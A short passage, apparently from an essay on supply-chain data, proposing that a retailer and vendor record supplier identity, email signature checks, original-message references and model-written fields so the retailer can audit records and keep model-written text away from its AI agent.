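A retailer and its vendor could already agree by contract to add a few ordinary fields to each record: the supplier's identity, the result of the signature check on the supplier's email, a reference to the original message, and a list of the fields that a model wrote. The retailer would still have to trust the vendor to fill these in honestly, but it could look up the original message when a record seemed wrong and keep model-written text away from its agent.
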